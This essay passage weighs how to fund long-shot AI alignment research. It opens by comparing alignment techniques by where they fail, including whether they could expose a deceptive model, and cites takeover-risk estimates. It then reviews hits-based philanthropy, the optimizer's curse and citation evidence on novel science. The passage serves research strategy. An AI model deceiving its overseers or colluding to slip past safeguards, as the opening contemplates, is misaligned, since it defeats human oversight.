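RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three cheapest techniques to adopt, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. In the table, the rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical, and the row for RLHF differs only on collusion, because people give the feedback themselves. All three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and they depend on someone being able to judge its answers. A company that used all three would have much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses.

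Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Debate might expose a deceptive model, which representation engineering may not do, and representation engineering holds up in four conditions that defeat debate. Apart from debate's uncertain cost, the pair's only gap is generalisation, which defeats six of the seven techniques. Soares's central worry is similar, so two quite different arguments point to much the same weakness, though neither provides measurements of it.

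The pair may also be weaker than it looks. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work on arbitrarily capable systems because it acts on whatever inside the model drives its behaviour. Soares expects tools for reading a model to fail when the model develops concepts that people have never seen. If he is right, both techniques would fail on extremely capable systems.

Dung and Mai want more research on generalisation and on fitting debate into ordinary training, and they want publicly funded projects to take up costly alternatives such as Scientist AI. More generally, they argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case current ones stop working.

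The analysis is exploratory and has clear limits. A list of possible failures does not show how likely each one is, so a technique with two weaknesses is not necessarily safer than one with five. Cost also differs from the other conditions, because a second safeguard can catch a deceptive model that the first one missed but cannot make the first one cheaper. Some techniques may not combine at all, since debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour together, while companies usually train these separately.

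### Why shared failures favour unlike approaches

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of some condition that defeats every current technique, which is in the middle of Christiano's range for existing methods breaking down. Suppose also that, without this condition, the current techniques together still fail 4 percent of the time. The total risk of failure is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 28 percent.

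Another technique of the familiar kind might halve the 4 percent, which would lower the total to 26.5 percent. A different kind of technique that worked only one time in ten when the shared condition arose, and added nothing otherwise, would lower the total to 25.5 percent. The different kind is more valuable here even though it usually fails.

The result reverses if shared failure is rare. With a 2 percent chance of the shared condition, the total risk starts at about 5.9 percent. The familiar technique would remove almost 2 percentage points, while the dissimilar one would remove only 0.2. Someone who thinks current techniques fail for separate reasons should therefore keep improving them and adding more of the same kind.

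The value of an unlikely approach depends on its chance of working when the others have failed, which can differ a good deal from its overall chance of working. An approach can be unpopular or use unfamiliar mathematics and still depend on the same assumption as the others. For example, a new way of collecting human judgments would add little protection against systems whose work people cannot judge.

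### What a long shot is worth in each case

If alignment is purely a strong-link problem, a long shot that succeeds where everything else has failed provides the full benefit of solving it. Funders also have a reason to fund long shots because everyone else is tempted to wait for a discovery and copy it. Once one method works, though, a second adds little, so the value of the remaining long shots falls sharply.

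If every developer has to use the method, the overall chance of success is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance that they all adopt it. With a 5 percent chance of discovery and the 63 percent chance of adoption from the earlier example, that is 3.2 percent. Raising the chance of discovery by one percentage point would add 0.63 points to the overall chance, while raising the chance of adoption by one point would add only 0.05. If discovery were 80 percent likely, a point on adoption would add 0.8, more than the 0.63 from a point on discovery. Some researchers think that existing methods are probably good enough and that a catastrophe would more likely come from people who neglected them. On that view, additional funding should go to adoption.

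If safety comes from several layers of safeguards, a long-shot agenda does not have to solve the whole problem. An interpretability project that fell far short of fully explaining a model might still catch a kind of deception that other safeguards miss. Because partial success has value, the payoff depends less on reaching a single threshold, which weakens the argument that one large prize justifies a long shot. The case for a long shot depends more on whether it fails in different circumstances from the existing safeguards.

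Scientist AI has the fewest clear weaknesses of the seven techniques, which makes it attractive as a protection against shared failure. But developers would have to train AI differently, and Dung and Mai expect the resulting systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors, so even a technical success might protect few people unless governments paid for it or required it.

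## Philanthropy that expects most grants to fail

Donors paid for unlikely projects long before anyone worked on alignment, and one large funder made a policy of it. Karnofsky called this policy hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He was willing to make grants that were more than 90 percent likely to fail, as long as their expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the good.

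Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considers them equally good. The case for hits-based giving therefore needs other reasons to think that risky grants are often better. Karnofsky offered three, and Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later statement based on his essay, adds a fourth.

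### Why risky grants might do more good

Some of philanthropy's greatest successes looked unpromising at first. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which set off the Green Revolution and, by common estimates, saved about a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely shunned the subject. A donor with one success of this size and a great many failures would still have done very well per dollar.

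Philanthropists are also freer than other funders. Governments have to justify their spending to voters and companies have to satisfy shareholders, but a foundation can support an unproven idea for decades. Coefficient Giving later added neglect as another reason to fund long shots. An idea with strong evidence and wide appeal has probably found funders already, so the best remaining opportunities often look strange or uncertain. This advantage would disappear if other, more cautious donors all adopted the same policy.

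The last reason to accept a high failure rate is an analogy with venture capital. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, funds that returned more than five times their investors' money earned about 90 percent of their returns from about 20 percent of their deals. They lost money on a larger share of deals than funds that returned two to three times their investors' money. Their advantage came from having more and larger big wins, which returned roughly 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times at average funds. A donor who copied their failure rate without their skill at finding big winners would waste money.

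### The funder's own hits and misses

Coefficient Giving's best-known hit began in 2017, when it made the first of several large grants to David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins with machine learning, then an unproven method. The laboratory's tools now underpin protein design, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He was already a leader in his field, though, so the grant was less of a gamble than backing an unknown researcher. The funder also supported campaigns against cages for hens when the largest farm-animal groups had budgets of only a few million dollars a year. More than 2,700 companies have since promised to go cage-free.

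Other grants have disappointed. Work on gene drives, which could spread a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. After COVID-19, advocacy for pandemic preparedness made a good start, but governments never authorised most of the proposed money. Many scientific projects ended without moving their fields forward, and some were never finished.

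The policy has become more moderate over time. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects many grants to do about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025 that he had once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks excellent grants exist at every level of risk. The organisation also spends heavily on safe grants. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new money that brings its commitments to $4.5 billion over three years for health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for strong evidence.

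### Choosing among unlikely projects

Karnofsky thought that a donor looking for hits should drop any rule that would have excluded the biggest ones. He did not require strong evidence, a high chance of success, the agreement of experts or a full written justification. He accepted that outsiders would often see the result as overconfident and would sometimes be right. He even defended taking advice from close friends, including people he lived with, because the organisation could lose some of its best ideas by excluding them. But he wanted staff to disclose such relationships and look for the best opposing arguments.

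He still asked whether each project addressed an important problem, whether other funders neglected that problem, and whether anyone could make progress on it. He also asked what would happen in the best plausible case and how much damage the project could do in the worst. He wanted somebody who knew the field deeply to be excited about the grant, and he wanted few people to make the decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but rarely extraordinary.

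The later statement is stricter in some ways. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records and asks its staff to forecast the results of grants. It also won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. That rule could exclude some speculative alignment theory, but probably not ARC's plan, which Christiano considers falsifiable.

### Looking for a hit rate

Famous successes cannot show how often risky grants succeed, because people remember them for having worked. Karnofsky responded to this objection in a footnote, arguing that the donors in his examples would have been on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues even before they made the gifts. If so, there were probably not thousands of similar donors who failed unnoticed. But the footnote does not give the number of grants those donors made or the number that failed.

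In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford planned to take the largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and divide the value of their biggest hits by their total spending. Hurford offered $1,500 for the research and later $2,000. The project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. Open Philanthropy had expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant, but Davis (2018) explained that it had changed its approach, partly because holding each grantee to account is less useful when a funder expects many failures.

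The best-measured record is that of Development Innovation Ventures, a programme of the American aid agency USAID, which funded 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. Nine of them, or 22 percent, later reached more than a million people. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded the programme, and three colleagues compared the cost of all 41 with the benefits of only five that had good data, including water treatment dispensers and affordable glasses. Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports their estimate of at least $17 in social benefit for every dollar spent.

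This is good evidence that a few successes can make up for many failures, because the calculation includes the failures. It gives weaker support to bets on untested ideas, because the programme gave small grants to pilots and larger ones only to innovations that had passed tests. The innovations that spread were also more likely to have started from established evidence.

A closer match to alignment is the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small and often speculative grants, some for work on AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) assessed 23 of these grants, worth about $800,000, after at least two years. Six did better than expected, five met expectations, six fell short, and six had too little public information to judge. One of the better-than-expected grants paid for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000,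 though this does not show that the videos made anyone safer. Sempere worked alone from brief internet searches and compared results with expectations, so the study gives little evidence of how many grants were hits.

Even a successful grant may achieve less than a donor hopes. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes how the research group Rethink Priorities compared seven vaccine development programmes with buying bed nets against malaria. If 60 percent of people received each vaccine, the best programmes were only about twice as cost-effective as bed nets. Four looked considerably worse than bed nets, and the worst, for Ebola, was 40 times worse. Smallpox vaccine research could be 30 times better than bed nets, but only if the calculation credited it with complete eradication.

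Not knowing the hit rate matters less for 10 percent bets than for much longer odds, because a funder can build its own record. If 50 independent grants each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one will succeed, so 50 failures would strongly suggest that the estimates were too high. If each grant is instead given a one-in-a-million chance, all 50 will almost certainly fail whether the estimates are right or a thousand times too high.

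Forecasts can provide a similar check. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had made about their grants. Events they gave a 10 percent chance or less, 6 percent on average, happened 12 percent of the time. Events they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only about half the time, though there were just eight of those. The staff usually scored their own predictions, and most concerned milestones such as hiring people or winning a policy commitment. Such predictions can therefore help check whether events a funder considers 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, but not whether the funder can judge how much good a success would do.

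### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

Suppose a funder is choosing among ten grants that would each save exactly 100 lives. The funder does not know this, and its estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 50 lives. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 177 lives. The funder picks that grant, expecting to save 177 people, and saves 100. None of its estimates was biased, but picking the highest one selects the grant with the largest overestimate.

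*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment on average. The mistake is still common among specialists. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 papers in *Management Science* on using data to choose a policy estimated the benefits with a method prone to the same error.

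The optimiser's curse does more harm when the options include long shots, because the options that are hardest to estimate are the most likely to get the highest estimates. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose true effects were drawn from one bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half the projects were well studied, with errors of about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and picking it over the best-looking well-studied project was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate overall.

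Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what the donor would have guessed before studying the project. If that guess is zero, the donor multiplies the estimate by

α = 1 / (1 + (s/t)²),

where s is the spread of the errors and t is the spread of the projects' true effects. In the simulation α is 0.8 for the well-studied projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones. An estimate of 250 lives therefore shrinks to 200 if the project is well studied and to 50 if it is speculative.

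The discount depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so a speculative project does not always deserve a larger one. If the speculative projects' true effects were also four times as widely spread, α would be 0.8 for both groups. Supporters of hits-based giving believe something like this, since they think a few unusual projects really are far better than the rest. But donors see only estimates, whose spread mixes real differences with errors. They therefore have to guess the discount, and a bad guess adds more error.

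GiveWell relies mainly on sceptical adjustments to individual inputs. It says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that these mostly guard against the optimizer's curse but leave room for improvement. For deworming, where the main evidence of higher incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, though its statement does not use the term "optimizer's curse". It treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, even when a risky one looks better on paper.

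A factor of 0.2 would cut Karnofsky's risky grant from 500 expected lives to 100, so it would have to look five times as good as the certain one to equal it. Some bets with a 10 percent chance of success can meet that standard. The estimate for a one-in-a-million bet can be much further off, because nobody can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million by judgement alone, and that difference changes the expected value a hundredfold.

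### Tiny chances of vast gains

A strict expected-value calculation can make very small probabilities decisive. A $1 million grant with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 5 billion people would save 5,000 on average, ten times as many as the certain grant in Karnofsky's example. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion future lives would beat both. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. A donor who follows such calculations without limit will always give to whoever describes the largest payoff, whatever the evidence for the alternatives.

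The correction for the optimizer's curse is a partial reply. Suppose projects' true effects have a spread of 100 lives, and the error in any large claim is about as big as the claim itself. A claim of 1,000 lives then shrinks to about 10, and a claim of 10,000 shrinks to about 1. Bigger claims count for less because the discount grows with the square of the error. But this result assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If they occasionally include enormous outliers, as the history of philanthropy suggests, large claims shrink less.

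Berger's answer is to avoid maximising a single quantity. He points out that almost any exchange rate between, say, animal suffering and human lives would send the whole budget to one cause. Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews by the weight it gives each, and maximises only within them. This protects malaria funding from speculative arguments about the far future, but it does not help a manager with an AI safety budget choose between a solid project and one that is extremely unlikely to succeed.

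Long-shot alignment agendas do not usually rely on tiny probabilities. A donor who ignored any chance below one in 10,000 could still take ARC's 10 percent seriously. But a single grant's contribution can look much smaller. In Christiano's example, ARC cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 19.6 percent. A grant that paid for a hundredth of that work would lower the risk by 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000, which is below the donor's cutoff. Yet a hundred such grants would produce the full 0.4-point reduction, so it makes more sense to apply the cutoff to the chance that the whole agenda works.

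### When a failed grant does harm

Venture capital is a poor comparison for grants whose failure could hurt other people, because a shareholder can lose only what they invested, while the harm from a grant has no such limit. One critic noted that the popular metaphor of hits-based giving as prospecting for gold misses this risk, since a funder can accidentally make a catastrophe more likely but a prospector cannot find a negative amount of gold.

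A grant can have a large impact without being beneficial. Karnofsky's list of hits includes the donors who built up the conservative legal movement in the United States, and he noted that he chose his examples for the size of their impact rather than for whether it was positive. Alignment research can have mixed effects too. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, but it also made models better products, which gave companies more reason to build stronger ones.

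The lower the chance of success, the less harm it takes to turn a good bet into a bad one. If a project succeeds with probability p, its expected value falls to zero when the average harm from a failure reaches p/(1 − p) times the value of a success. At a 10 percent chance, that is a ninth of the value of a success. In Karnofsky's example, where a success would prevent 5,000 deaths, failures would have to cause about 556 deaths on average to cancel the expected benefit. At a one-in-a-million chance, average harm of about a millionth of the value of a success is enough, and few people could rule that out for a project that involves advanced AI.

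Making many grants does not remove this danger. A portfolio helps with ordinary failures because one success can make up for them all, but one disaster can outweigh every success. If each of 100 independent grants has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one. At 0.1 percent each, the chance is still 9.5 percent. Funders therefore have to limit the possible damage from each grant separately, and both versions of the hits-based policy tell staff to consider the worst plausible case.

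The policy of letting one enthusiastic expert decide helps unusual ideas get funded, but it also leaves fewer people to spot a danger. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is then 65 percent. A funder could let a single expert approve projects that would only lose money if they failed, but require wider agreement for projects that might do serious harm.

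Under that rule, much of the theoretical work on alignment would need little extra scrutiny, since a failed attempt to explain a neural network mainly costs salaries and computing time. Automated alignment research would need more, since its tools could help companies build more capable AI even if it never solved alignment.

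## Whether novel and risky research pays off in science

Foundations rarely publish enough about their failed grants to show how often risky grants succeed. Science has a much larger record. Researchers can score millions of papers for how unusual their ideas are and count how often later papers cite them. In the best-known studies, unusual papers received more citations on average and more often became major successes, but some did worse than ordinary papers. Most of this evidence covers only projects that ended in a published paper.

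### New combinations of journals

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, treated a new idea as a new combination of old ones. For each research paper from 2001, they checked whether any two of the journals it cited had never appeared together in an earlier reference list, going back to 1980. A new pair counted for more if the two journals had little in common. A paper's novelty score is

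N = Σ (1 − cos(i, j)),

where the sum covers every new pair of journals i and j. The term cos(i, j) is close to 1 if earlier papers cited i and j alongside the same other journals, and close to 0 if they did not.

For example, a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann described a tissue slicer inside an electron microscope, which let the microscope photograph a block of brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, each joining a materials science journal to one in the life sciences. The paper's total novelty score of 5.79 put it in the top 1 percent of its field.

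About 89 percent of papers contained no new pair and scored zero. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 percent of its field, and moderately novel if it had a new pair but a lower score. Their early summary on VoxEU refers to 1,056,936 papers. The fuller analysis has 1,038,238 observations from 661,643 distinct papers, because they counted a paper once in each field it belonged to.

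They followed citations for 15 years and compared novel papers with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of authors and number of references.

| Compared with papers without new pairs | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 3% higher | 16% higher |
| Dispersion of citations | no clear difference | 18% higher |
| Odds of reaching the top 1% by citations | 13% higher | 57% higher |

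Dispersion here is a number α in the formula

variance = m + αm²,

where m is the average number of citations. Suppose ordinary papers average 20 citations and α is 1, so their standard deviation is about 20.5. Raising m by 16 percent and α by 18 percent gives a standard deviation of about 25.7, an increase of a quarter. The results therefore spread out faster than the average rises.

Highly novel papers had 18 percent higher odds than other papers of landing in the top tenth by citations rather than the middle 80 percent, and 15 percent higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth rather than the middle. Their odds of reaching the top 1 percent were 57 percent higher, but the absolute gain is small. If an ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6 percent.

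In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They pulled ahead from the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. Much of the highly novel papers' eventual success came from other fields, where their odds of reaching the top 1 percent were 95 percent higher. They had no significant advantage within their own field.

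The size of these effects depends on details of the analysis. The early summary used a slightly shorter period and put the increase in the odds of a top-1-percent paper at 40 percent instead of 57. The main analysis also ignored any new pair that no other paper reused within three years, which excluded some unsuccessful combinations. Wang and colleagues report that their findings held when they dropped this rule.

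### Familiar and unfamiliar chemicals

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured novelty by what scientists studied instead of what they cited. They used about 6.5 million abstracts to map biomedical chemistry as a network. Each chemical is a point, and a link joins any two chemicals that have appeared in the same article. Chemicals that often appear together form clusters, which roughly match subfields. A link in a new article can be one of five types:

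- *Jump:* at least one of the chemicals is new to the network.
- *New consolidation:* the article is the first to link two known chemicals in the same cluster.
- *New bridge:* the article is the first to link two known chemicals in different clusters.
- *Repeat consolidation:* the article returns to a known link within a cluster.
- *Repeat bridge:* the article returns to a known link between clusters.

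Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of links repeated known ones. New links between known chemicals made up 12.4 percent, and jumps made up 1.8 percent. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Many untried links are surely not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were still missing opportunities.

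The study measured reward by counting each paper's citations over three years. Papers with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link between known chemicals and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. Citations also varied more among papers that used the less common strategies.

A project may never produce a paper, so its expected citations are p × c, where p is the chance that it produces one and c is the average number of citations such a paper receives. A jump matches a repeat project's expected citations only if its p is at least 8.38/12.90, or 65 percent, of the repeat project's. If 80 percent of repeat projects lead to a paper, for example, at least 52 percent of jumps must do so. For a new link between known chemicals, the threshold is 76 percent of the repeat project's p.

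Foster and colleagues thought that jumps probably fail more often than this, and concluded that the extra citations do not make up for the risk. But they had no data on failed projects, so the conclusion rests on their judgement. They also counted citations for only three years. If recognition comes as slowly as Wang and colleagues found, counting citations for longer might favour the riskier projects more.

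They then suggested that scientists take risks in the hope of exceptional recognition. They examined 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry wrote in the 30 years before their award. The winners used jumps and new consolidations more often than other scientists. The difference was small in absolute terms but substantial relative to how rare these strategies are.

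This comparison starts with prizewinners, so it doesn't show how likely a risk-taker is to win. Suppose one scientist in 1,000 wins a major prize, and winners are 50 percent more likely than scientists in general to take a certain kind of risk. A scientist who takes that risk would have a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of a prize. The risk itself may not cause the higher chance, since gifted or well-funded scientists may find it easier to attempt unusual work. Foster and colleagues left open whether high achievers start risky projects more often, choose them better or are luckier.

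### Scientists with more freedom to fail

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, followed scientists instead of papers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, funds people rather than projects and urges them to take risks. It usually appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time, and keeps paying for two years if it doesn't renew them. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specified project over three to five years, and scientists with few results struggle to renew it.

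The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still relied on grants such as those from NIH. The HHMI scientists were ahead from the start, averaging 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent by citations, compared with 3.7 for the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to comparison scientists with similar records and left out 49 people who had no good match. Their preferred method also compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment date.

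By that method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number in the top 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number in the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups performed about equally for three years, and the gap opened after four or five. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones.

HHMI scientists also produced 35 percent more flops than the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues defined a flop as a paper that ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. But people who publish more papers usually have more bad ones. In the two weighted comparisons that cover both outcomes, flops rose by 31 to 37 percent and all papers by about 25 percent. The share of papers that flopped therefore rose by less than a tenth, while the share in the top 1 percent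 rose by at least half. This looks more like an improvement concentrated among the best papers than an equal rise in very good and very bad ones.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its judges may have recognised people who were about to do their best work. Its scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. Talented students may also have sought out their laboratories. The science blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also question whether it could expand, partly because leading scientists spend so much time giving HHMI investigators detailed feedback.

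The study is good evidence for giving proven scientists money, time and freedom together. It is weaker evidence for funding an unlikely idea from someone without a track record, since HHMI selected its scientists largely for their past achievements.

### Larger and more recent studies

Novelty has been linked more consistently to a wider spread of citations than to a higher average. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) covers 22 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2020. It measures novelty by the length of the shortest route connecting all of a paper's topics on a map of earlier research, so papers that join distant topics score highly. With all five ways of measuring distance that were tested, more novel papers had more widely spread citations and a better chance of reaching the top 1 percent. Average citations rose slightly with novelty under four of the distance measures and fell under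 the fifth.

Conventional work with a little novelty may be the most successful. In 2013 Uzzi and colleagues found that about 9 percent of papers citing mostly familiar pairs of journals and a few unusual pairs were among the 5 percent most cited. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reproduced the relationship with almost 38 million papers. It also describes Fleming's earlier study of patents, in which citation counts for new combinations of technologies varied more but were lower on average.

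Other studies find little or no benefit from novelty, at least in the first few years. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant change in five-year citations for papers that introduced a new topic. The estimate was close to zero, with a margin of error from about 14 percent fewer citations to 13 percent more, so a modest gain is still possible. Liang, Mao and Li studied 700,000 papers and found that the most and least novel received more citations over three and five years than those in between. According to their summary in Information Matters (2022), more novel papers tended to receive fewer citations in the first year.

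Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, studied manuscripts that scientists had submitted to journals, before publication. Novelty was not strongly associated with either the average or the riskiness of the manuscripts' citations. This is some reason to doubt that novel research is simply high-risk and high-reward, although a project that fails completely may never become a manuscript.

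Citations may also reflect how active a field is. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) measured whether a paper was in a fast-moving area separately from how far it was from other work. Among papers close to existing work, 29.1 percent of those in fast-moving areas became highly cited, 1.6 times the rate in slower areas. Being far from other work raised the rate by only 1.6 percentage points in slower areas and 3.4 points in fast-moving ones. Few researchers work in a neglected area and could cite a paper there, so it may receive little attention however good it is.

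Citations also vary with the kind of novelty. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 papers in *Nature Communications*. Papers in which only the results were new received more citations than papers whose theory, methods and results were all new. Almost every paper fell into one of these two groups, so the comparison does not show whether novel papers receive more citations than papers that are not novel.

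### What novelty and citations leave out

Current measures of novelty are poor at recognising great discoveries. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* matched 172 Nobel Prize-winning papers with other papers from the same year, journal and subfield. Measures based on pairs of topics scored between 48 and 54 percent at telling the two groups apart, where 50 percent is chance. The paper's new measure scored between 52 and 59 percent. In a similar test, a measure based on new combinations of phrases did best, at about 67 percent.

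Novelty is also different from risk. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of James Allison, who spent years trying to treat cancer by blocking a molecule that restrains the immune system. Other treatments based on the immune system had disappointed, doctors were sceptical and drug companies were uninterested. The resulting drug won approval in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. A measure of new combinations would miss this risk, because he was continuing an existing line of work. An alignment group that pursues the same unlikely theory for ten years would score low on that measure for the same reason.

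In one survey, scientists rated whether the work in their 2009 papers was in an area with a high risk of failure and a high reward for success. Franzoni and Stephan report that the papers rated as risky had both a higher average number of citations and a wider spread. These ratings come closer to measuring risk itself, but the scientists gave them after the work had succeeded well enough to appear in a journal.

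Franzoni and Stephan would rather have experts judge the risk before a project begins. The experts would estimate the chance p that the method works, the chance q that the expected result then appears, and the value u of that result. The main result contributes p × q × u to the project's expected value, and the experts add a similar estimate for useful by-products. For example, if p is 20 percent, q is 50 percent and u is 100, the main result contributes 10. A 40 percent chance of a by-product worth 10 adds another 4. By-products can make a project worthwhile even when it goes wrong. The team behind IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, first placed instruments where bubbles spoiled the signal, but realised that they had the world's most sensitive detector of exploding stars.

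Citations are a weak guide to whether a problem has been solved. They show that other researchers found a paper useful, or at least worth discussing. The pattern of citations from other fields suggests that a highly novel alignment paper might become famous in neuroscience or economics, but it could do so without making any AI system safer. A method that worked could also be rarely cited if only a few developers needed it.

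### Failed projects and the average payoff

In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues open their paper with this story. Databases of published papers largely omit the projects of scientists who ignored similar advice and found nothing.

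Foster and colleagues' calculation for jumps can show how much these missing projects matter. If failed projects earn no citations, the advantage of novel work would disappear at the publication rate shown in the table, given as a share of the rate for ordinary projects.

| Advantage among published papers | Publication rate at which it disappears |
|---|---|
| Highly novel papers (Wang and colleagues): 16% more citations on average | 86% of the ordinary rate |
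| New link between known chemicals (Foster and colleagues): 31% more citations on average | 76% |
| New chemical (Foster and colleagues): 54% more citations on average | 65% |
| Highly novel papers (Wang and colleagues): about 1.6% reach the top 1% | about 64% |

If 80 percent of ordinary projects produce a paper, 69 percent of highly novel projects must do so to match the ordinary projects' average citations per project. Only about 51 percent must do so to match their number of top-1-percent papers per project. A fairly small number of unpublished failures could therefore erase the novel projects' advantage in average citations, but their advantage in top papers could remain even with many more. Counting the failures as zeros would also widen the spread of results relative to the average. These figures don't account for differences in time or money, and novel projects would need higher publication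 rates if they took more of either.

The evidence that novel work has a wider spread of outcomes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has a higher average. Among published papers, novel work often has both, but nobody has shown that the higher average remains once failed projects are counted. The HHMI study avoids part of this problem because scientists whose projects fail will publish fewer papers. Its scientists still did better, but they also had more money and unusually strong records.

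The larger number of major successes is somewhat encouraging for a funder who needs only one excellent result, because a wide spread of outcomes is valuable when the best attempt counts and failures do little harm. There is much less evidence to support funding novel and risky research if the goal is for each grant to do more good on average.

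## Why researchers and reviewers avoid risk

A field can benefit from risky research even when few of its members have reason to do any. The field keeps whatever works, while a researcher whose project fails may have nothing to show an employer. This can lead individuals to avoid risky work, and research groups that take it on may be less likely to survive. Funders often make the problem worse when they choose among proposals.

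### Rewarding results when nobody can see effort

Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), start from a problem that many employers face. The scientific community hands out jobs and prestige, but it sees only what scientists publish, not how hard they work or how risky their projects are. A scientist with no results may have attempted something difficult or may have done very little.

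In their model, each scientist chooses an effort e and a risk r, both between 0 and 1. The project then produces a result of value v, which is zero if the result is unpublishable. The risk r is the chance that a scientist who works as hard as possible still ends up with nothing to publish. Riskier projects produce more valuable papers when they succeed. Effort has a personal cost c(e), while risk costs nothing in itself. The community gives a reward w(v) for a result of value v, so the scientist's expected payoff is

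E[u(w(v))] − c(e),

where u(w) is the satisfaction that a reward w brings. Each extra unit of reward adds less satisfaction than the one before, so scientists dislike gambling with their livelihoods. Total rewards cannot exceed a budget that grows with the community's output.

If the community could see effort, it could give everyone who worked hard the same reward, whatever they found. Scientists would then have no reason to avoid risk, even if nobody could see how risky their projects were. But when effort is invisible, equal rewards give people no reason to work. The community therefore has to reward published results more than unpublished ones, which penalises anyone whose risky project fails.

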